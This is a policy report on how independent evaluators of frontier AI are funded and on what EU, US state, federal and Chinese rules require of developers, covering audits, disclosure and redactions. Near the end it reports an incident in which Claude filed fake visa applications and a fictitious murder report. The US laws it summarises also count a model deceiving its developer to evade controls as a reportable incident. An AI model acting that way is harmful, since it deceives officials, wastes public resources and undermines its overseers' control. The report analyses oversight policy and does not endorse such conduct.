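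Enron is the standard warning about auditors who depend financially on their clients. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use this case in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight. They add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management. Brundage and colleagues also blame auditors' reliance on a few large clients for failures such as Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company. This danger is particularly great in AI because there are so few frontier developers. For example, an evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one.

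Companies can also get a favourable report from honest evaluators by shopping around. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the credit rating they wanted, according to Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists. If each of three AI evaluators independently has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a company that hires all three and publishes only the best report raises its chance of a false clearance from 20% to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Requiring companies to register every audit before it starts would expose this practice, just as registering tests would expose selective benchmark results.

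An experiment with pollution audits gives better evidence than scandals of how often client payment distorts findings, because people study scandals only after an audit has failed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other inspectors to repeat some measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

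The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they would be harder to arrange for AI audits. An inspector can measure a chimney again with another instrument, but a second AI evaluator needs the same version of the model and may disagree with the first about what to measure.

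### How evaluators pay their way now

METR relies mainly on donations. It doesn't take money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. But it accepts free tokens from developers, which let it run their models without paying. A hacking test like the one in the July 2025 joint exercise could use 3 billion tokens, which would cost $30,000 at $10 per million.

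In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, CNBC reported. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but METR is clearly much richer than it was. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a forum post (under the username elizabethbarnes) that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, so it has to compete with those companies on pay.

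Other evaluators have different sources of income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that had given Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, announced $40 million in new funding in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

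Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and model behaviour inside Anthropic. It cited the urgency of the work and said that, in the long term, evaluators should be funded from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which plan to use their own money for the pilots. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may be under less financial pressure than a small evaluator. But it could hope for more work from Anthropic, and readers of its reports should know who paid for them.

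### Other ways to pay

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can stop paying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The evaluator has a reason to please its client |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | The fund, or companies that leave it | Companies may gain influence over the fund |
| Donors | Donors, by deciding whom to support | Donors | Their priorities may change or differ from the public's |
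| Government | A public agency | The agency or legislature | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| An insurer | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | The insurer or the developer | The insurer has little reason to care about losses it doesn't cover |

Whoever pays for an evaluation, a developer can stop it by withdrawing access, unless a contract or law prevents this. METR refuses company money, which protects it from threats to its income, but it still needs developers to give it access.

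Koivula and Tlaie propose a common AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025. Those spending figures appear to cover all capital spending, so the contributions would be smaller if some of it were unrelated to AI. Still, a handful of companies could together provide more each year than METR has raised in commitments.

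An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have to meet eligibility criteria and would rotate between companies after a set period, so that they didn't grow too close to any of them. They would also have a protected way to report interference. Rotation has a drawback while evaluators are scarce, because a team that has spent a year learning one company's systems would have to start again elsewhere. For now, it might be better to keep the same organisation and replace only the lead evaluator.

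The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar separation under federal oversight. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Neutral assignment directly addresses the problem of companies shopping for lenient auditors, and it resembles the system that worked in Gujarat. The opt-in fee is the weak part of the plan, because a company that expects a bad report can stay out unless customers, insurers or the law give it a reason to join.

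Philanthropic funding already works, and it lets METR and others study questions that no client would pay to have answered. But a few donors decide which dangers get attention, and an evaluator that depends on one donor may hesitate to reach conclusions that the donor dislikes. Donors may also own shares in AI companies, so evaluators should disclose their donors' interests as well as their own.

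Public money already supports some AI evaluation work. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office to advise on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and it also receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Governments can pay for tests that serve the public but have no commercial value. But their priorities can change after an election, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies. Multi-year funding would give evaluators some protection.

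Insurance is an older way to pay for inspections, and insurers want accurate ones because they pay when something goes wrong. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. AI insurers have begun to link cover to testing. For example, the American Institute of CPAs and AIUC, an AI insurance company, offer a joint package that combines an established audit of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

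This incentive works best for frequent, limited losses, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. An insurer can use many such claims to set its prices. It has no record of claims from an AI-assisted pandemic, and if its policy pays at most $1 billion, it has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that make developers responsible for the harm their models cause. Even then, a developer can't pay more than it owns, so insurers could support audits of ordinary failures while pooled or public money pays for tests of catastrophic ones.

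## What laws and voluntary agreements require of developers

The EU and three US states now have laws that limit developers' freedom to refuse auditors or keep results private, and six companies made similar voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026. These laws and commitments differ in which companies they cover, what the companies must test or disclose, who sees the results, who sets the standard, and what happens to companies that break it.

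### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Most of these companies must keep technical documentation for regulators, and all must publish a summary of their training data. The summary might show that a company collected text from a site that hosts a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark's questions ended up in the training data.

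The EU AI Act's duty to test models applies only to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but its Code of Practice usually does. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

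Under that chapter, companies must have qualified independent evaluators test each systemic-risk model, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a loophole, because evaluators are scarce and may turn down a company that offers poor terms.

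By the time a company releases the model, it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report with its test results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Companies publish a summary of this report only where people need it to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Officials who read the full report must protect the company's trade secrets.

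The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't show whether it is obeying the law or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Office's evaluators therefore don't need an invitation from the developer, unlike the evaluators inside OpenAI.

The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have had to follow the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

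### Three American state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first of three state laws that share much of their wording. The others are New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

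These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, respond to test results and use outside assessors. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

All three laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control. If a company discovers that its model treats tenants unfairly, none of the three laws requires it to disclose this.

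| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
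| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the states chooses the tests or the score at which a model counts as too dangerous. Each company makes those choices in its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own rules. This gives companies a reason to promise little. In California and Illinois, for example, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" the use of third parties, so a company could probably comply by describing a very small role for them.

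New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might be able to use that power to require more detailed frameworks without a new law. But the legislature removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier versions of the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

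The main duties cover companies with at least $500 million in revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. These companies may worry more about bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit.

### What companies may redact

All three state laws let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years.

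The trade secret exception is the easiest to apply too broadly. A company could argue that its prompts, its test harness and the number of attempts it allowed are all trade secrets, even though readers need these details to interpret a score. None of the laws requires an official to approve redactions in advance, so an unjustified redaction might stand until an attorney general challenges it.

Some reports never reach the public. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own staff's use of a model. All three states exempt both these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, and will publish only anonymised totals of the incidents.

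Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims easier to verify. Researchers could load these summaries into a shared database such as Every Eval Ever, although the law doesn't specify which settings they must include.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

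Each large developer will hire its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the originals of redacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. In the report, the auditor must describe the methods used, the kinds of information examined and any conflicts of interest.

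The auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. Suppose a framework treats a model as dangerous if it scores at least 40% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The auditor should notice if the company never ran the test. But if the model scored 39%, the auditor could report full compliance even if most experts thought the threshold should have been 20%.

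Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access, but the law still allows the redactions. An attorney general who sued the developer could probably obtain more through the courts, but without a lawsuit, the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the evidence.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that under Illinois' AI accountability bill, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House 110–0.

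TechNet's objection is weaker because the law does not require auditors to certify that models are safe, and much of what they must check has a yes-or-no answer. However, they will have little agreed guidance for judging the quality of a company's internal controls. Lawmakers delayed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives the field some time to develop that guidance.

California and Illinois also protect employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, and in Illinois to the emergency management agency. Neither list includes outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to an embedded evaluator, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers might have done, can't rely on these provisions.

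### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
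2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives both sets of reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies being audited will write the audit rules. National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor, specify what the auditor must test, or require anyone to publish the results. It has no penalties or government supervisor. A company that lied about its audits could still break ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that quietly dropped the audits might face no legal consequences.

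The original document contained no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on X. By 31 December 2026, each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same date, each will also announce how it plans to put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

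Each company will write its own internal standards, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards for the auditor to apply. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Since the accord doesn't set a minimum scope, OpenAI could arguably meet the third commitment with Transluce's six-week study alone.

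Supporters argue that the voluntary accord will work because companies have enough to lose. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said it set expectations for oversight and transparency.

A company has an interest in exposing a rival that cuts corners, but it can't see the rival's private tests any better than the public can. It may also hesitate to demand strict audits because it would have to undergo them too.

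National Law Review makes a better case for the accord. It argues that a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may outlast detailed technical rules, which soon become obsolete. It also values the board committee, because the managers who want to launch a model on time aren't the best people to decide whether a bad test result should delay it. But a binding law could include all of this, and the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into laws or regulations.

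### Secret federal benchmarks

Trump had earlier set up a voluntary system for government testing through an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). Federal agencies must develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

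Government testers can check a company's claims without revealing dangerous questions, but outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good. In August, after officials met leading AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Their complaint is fair because, although the government has good reason to hide the attack questions, it could probably publish a general account of what it measures and how it decides which models to test.

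### How China tests models

China already requires tests before release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that companies use only internally. If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must complete a security assessment and register with the government.

Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers write at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment. The questions cover 31 risks, including discrimination and breaches of "core socialist values". Reviewers draw at least 1,000 of the questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. With 1,000 questions, a model whose true pass rate was 88% would pass only about 3% of the time.

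The developer can run the assessment itself or hire a third party, so it could write easy questions. But officials also test models with questions before approving them, the Financial Times reported in 2024. Officials can also ask the developer to explain its training data and algorithms, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. A company that breaks the rules can receive a warning or have to suspend its service.

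Chinese regulators can therefore check a developer's claims more directly than American states can. But the government publishes lists of registered services without their detailed test results, so outsiders can't judge the tests. As the political questions show, governments can use model testing for censorship as well as safety.

### Proposals in the United States

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology surveyed third-party assessment proposals from US state legislatures, Congress, the White House and industry. Some state proposals have since become law. In June two California lawmakers announced that they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The governor signed both bills, which cover verification organisations and AI auditors, in September.

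The most important federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. It would greatly expand the Illinois idea of independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It also addresses whether federal law should override state laws, known as preemption, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Senator Marsha Blackburn's separate proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would set up a broad national framework for AI.

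OpenAI published its own blueprint in the same week as the Great American AI Act. It proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A single national law would spare companies from filing similar reports with three states and protect people in the other 47. But if Congress copied California's version and overrode the other states' laws, it would abolish Illinois's audit requirement, perhaps before anyone had carried out an audit.

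Federal bills that don't pass before the Congress elected in November convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The administration's task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of the announcement on 4 October, or by around the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The state laws will remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

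### Who would learn of a bad result

Suppose that in March 2028 a large American developer tests a new model with its safeguards off and finds that it can guide a user through making a biological weapon. The company has signed both the EU Code of Practice and the White House accord. Its next steps determine who else learns of the result.

| | The company shelves the model | Only its staff use the model | The company releases the model with safeguards |
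|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably nobody outside, unless officials ask | Probably nobody outside, unless officials ask | The AI Office gets the results; the public may get a summary |
| California and New York | Nobody outside | The state gets a confidential summary, if the test counts as an assessment of internal use | The public gets a summary, with redactions |
| Illinois | Perhaps the auditor | The same as California and New York, and probably the auditor | The public gets a summary, with redactions; the auditor can probably see the full result |
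| White House accord | The internal team; perhaps the auditor and board committee | The internal team, and probably the auditor and board committee | The internal team, and probably the auditor and board committee |

The short deadlines for reporting incidents don't apply when a company discovers a dangerous ability in a test. In all three states, a critical safety incident requires death, injury or other serious harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

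The state laws require developers to report assessments of risk "resulting from internal use". If only the company's staff use the model, the company could still argue that it need not report its test because the test measured what customers might do with the model. Officials could dispute this only if they knew about the test.

If the company releases the model in the United States, it must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework. Suppose it adds safeguards, tests the model again and gets a reassuring score. It should disclose both results if both tests were part of its framework. But it might treat the first test as exploratory research and publish only the second result. That could break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company acted reasonably and in good faith. In the EU, the AI Office would be better able to notice the missing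 result because it would receive a much fuller report and could demand more documents.

The White House is stricter about actual incidents than the accord is about test results. In autumn 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had filed fake visa applications with the State Department and reported a fictitious murder to the Philadelphia police. The task force responded that companies must report such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", but named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Unlike a bad test result, which a company can keep private, the visa applications and the police report reached outsiders.

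If the company also hides the result from its auditor, the public's best chance of learning about it may be an employee who reports it. In California and Illinois, the law would protect a safety employee who told the attorney general and had good reason to believe the danger was serious. States could rely less on employees to come forward if they required developers to register each test for catastrophic dangers before running it.
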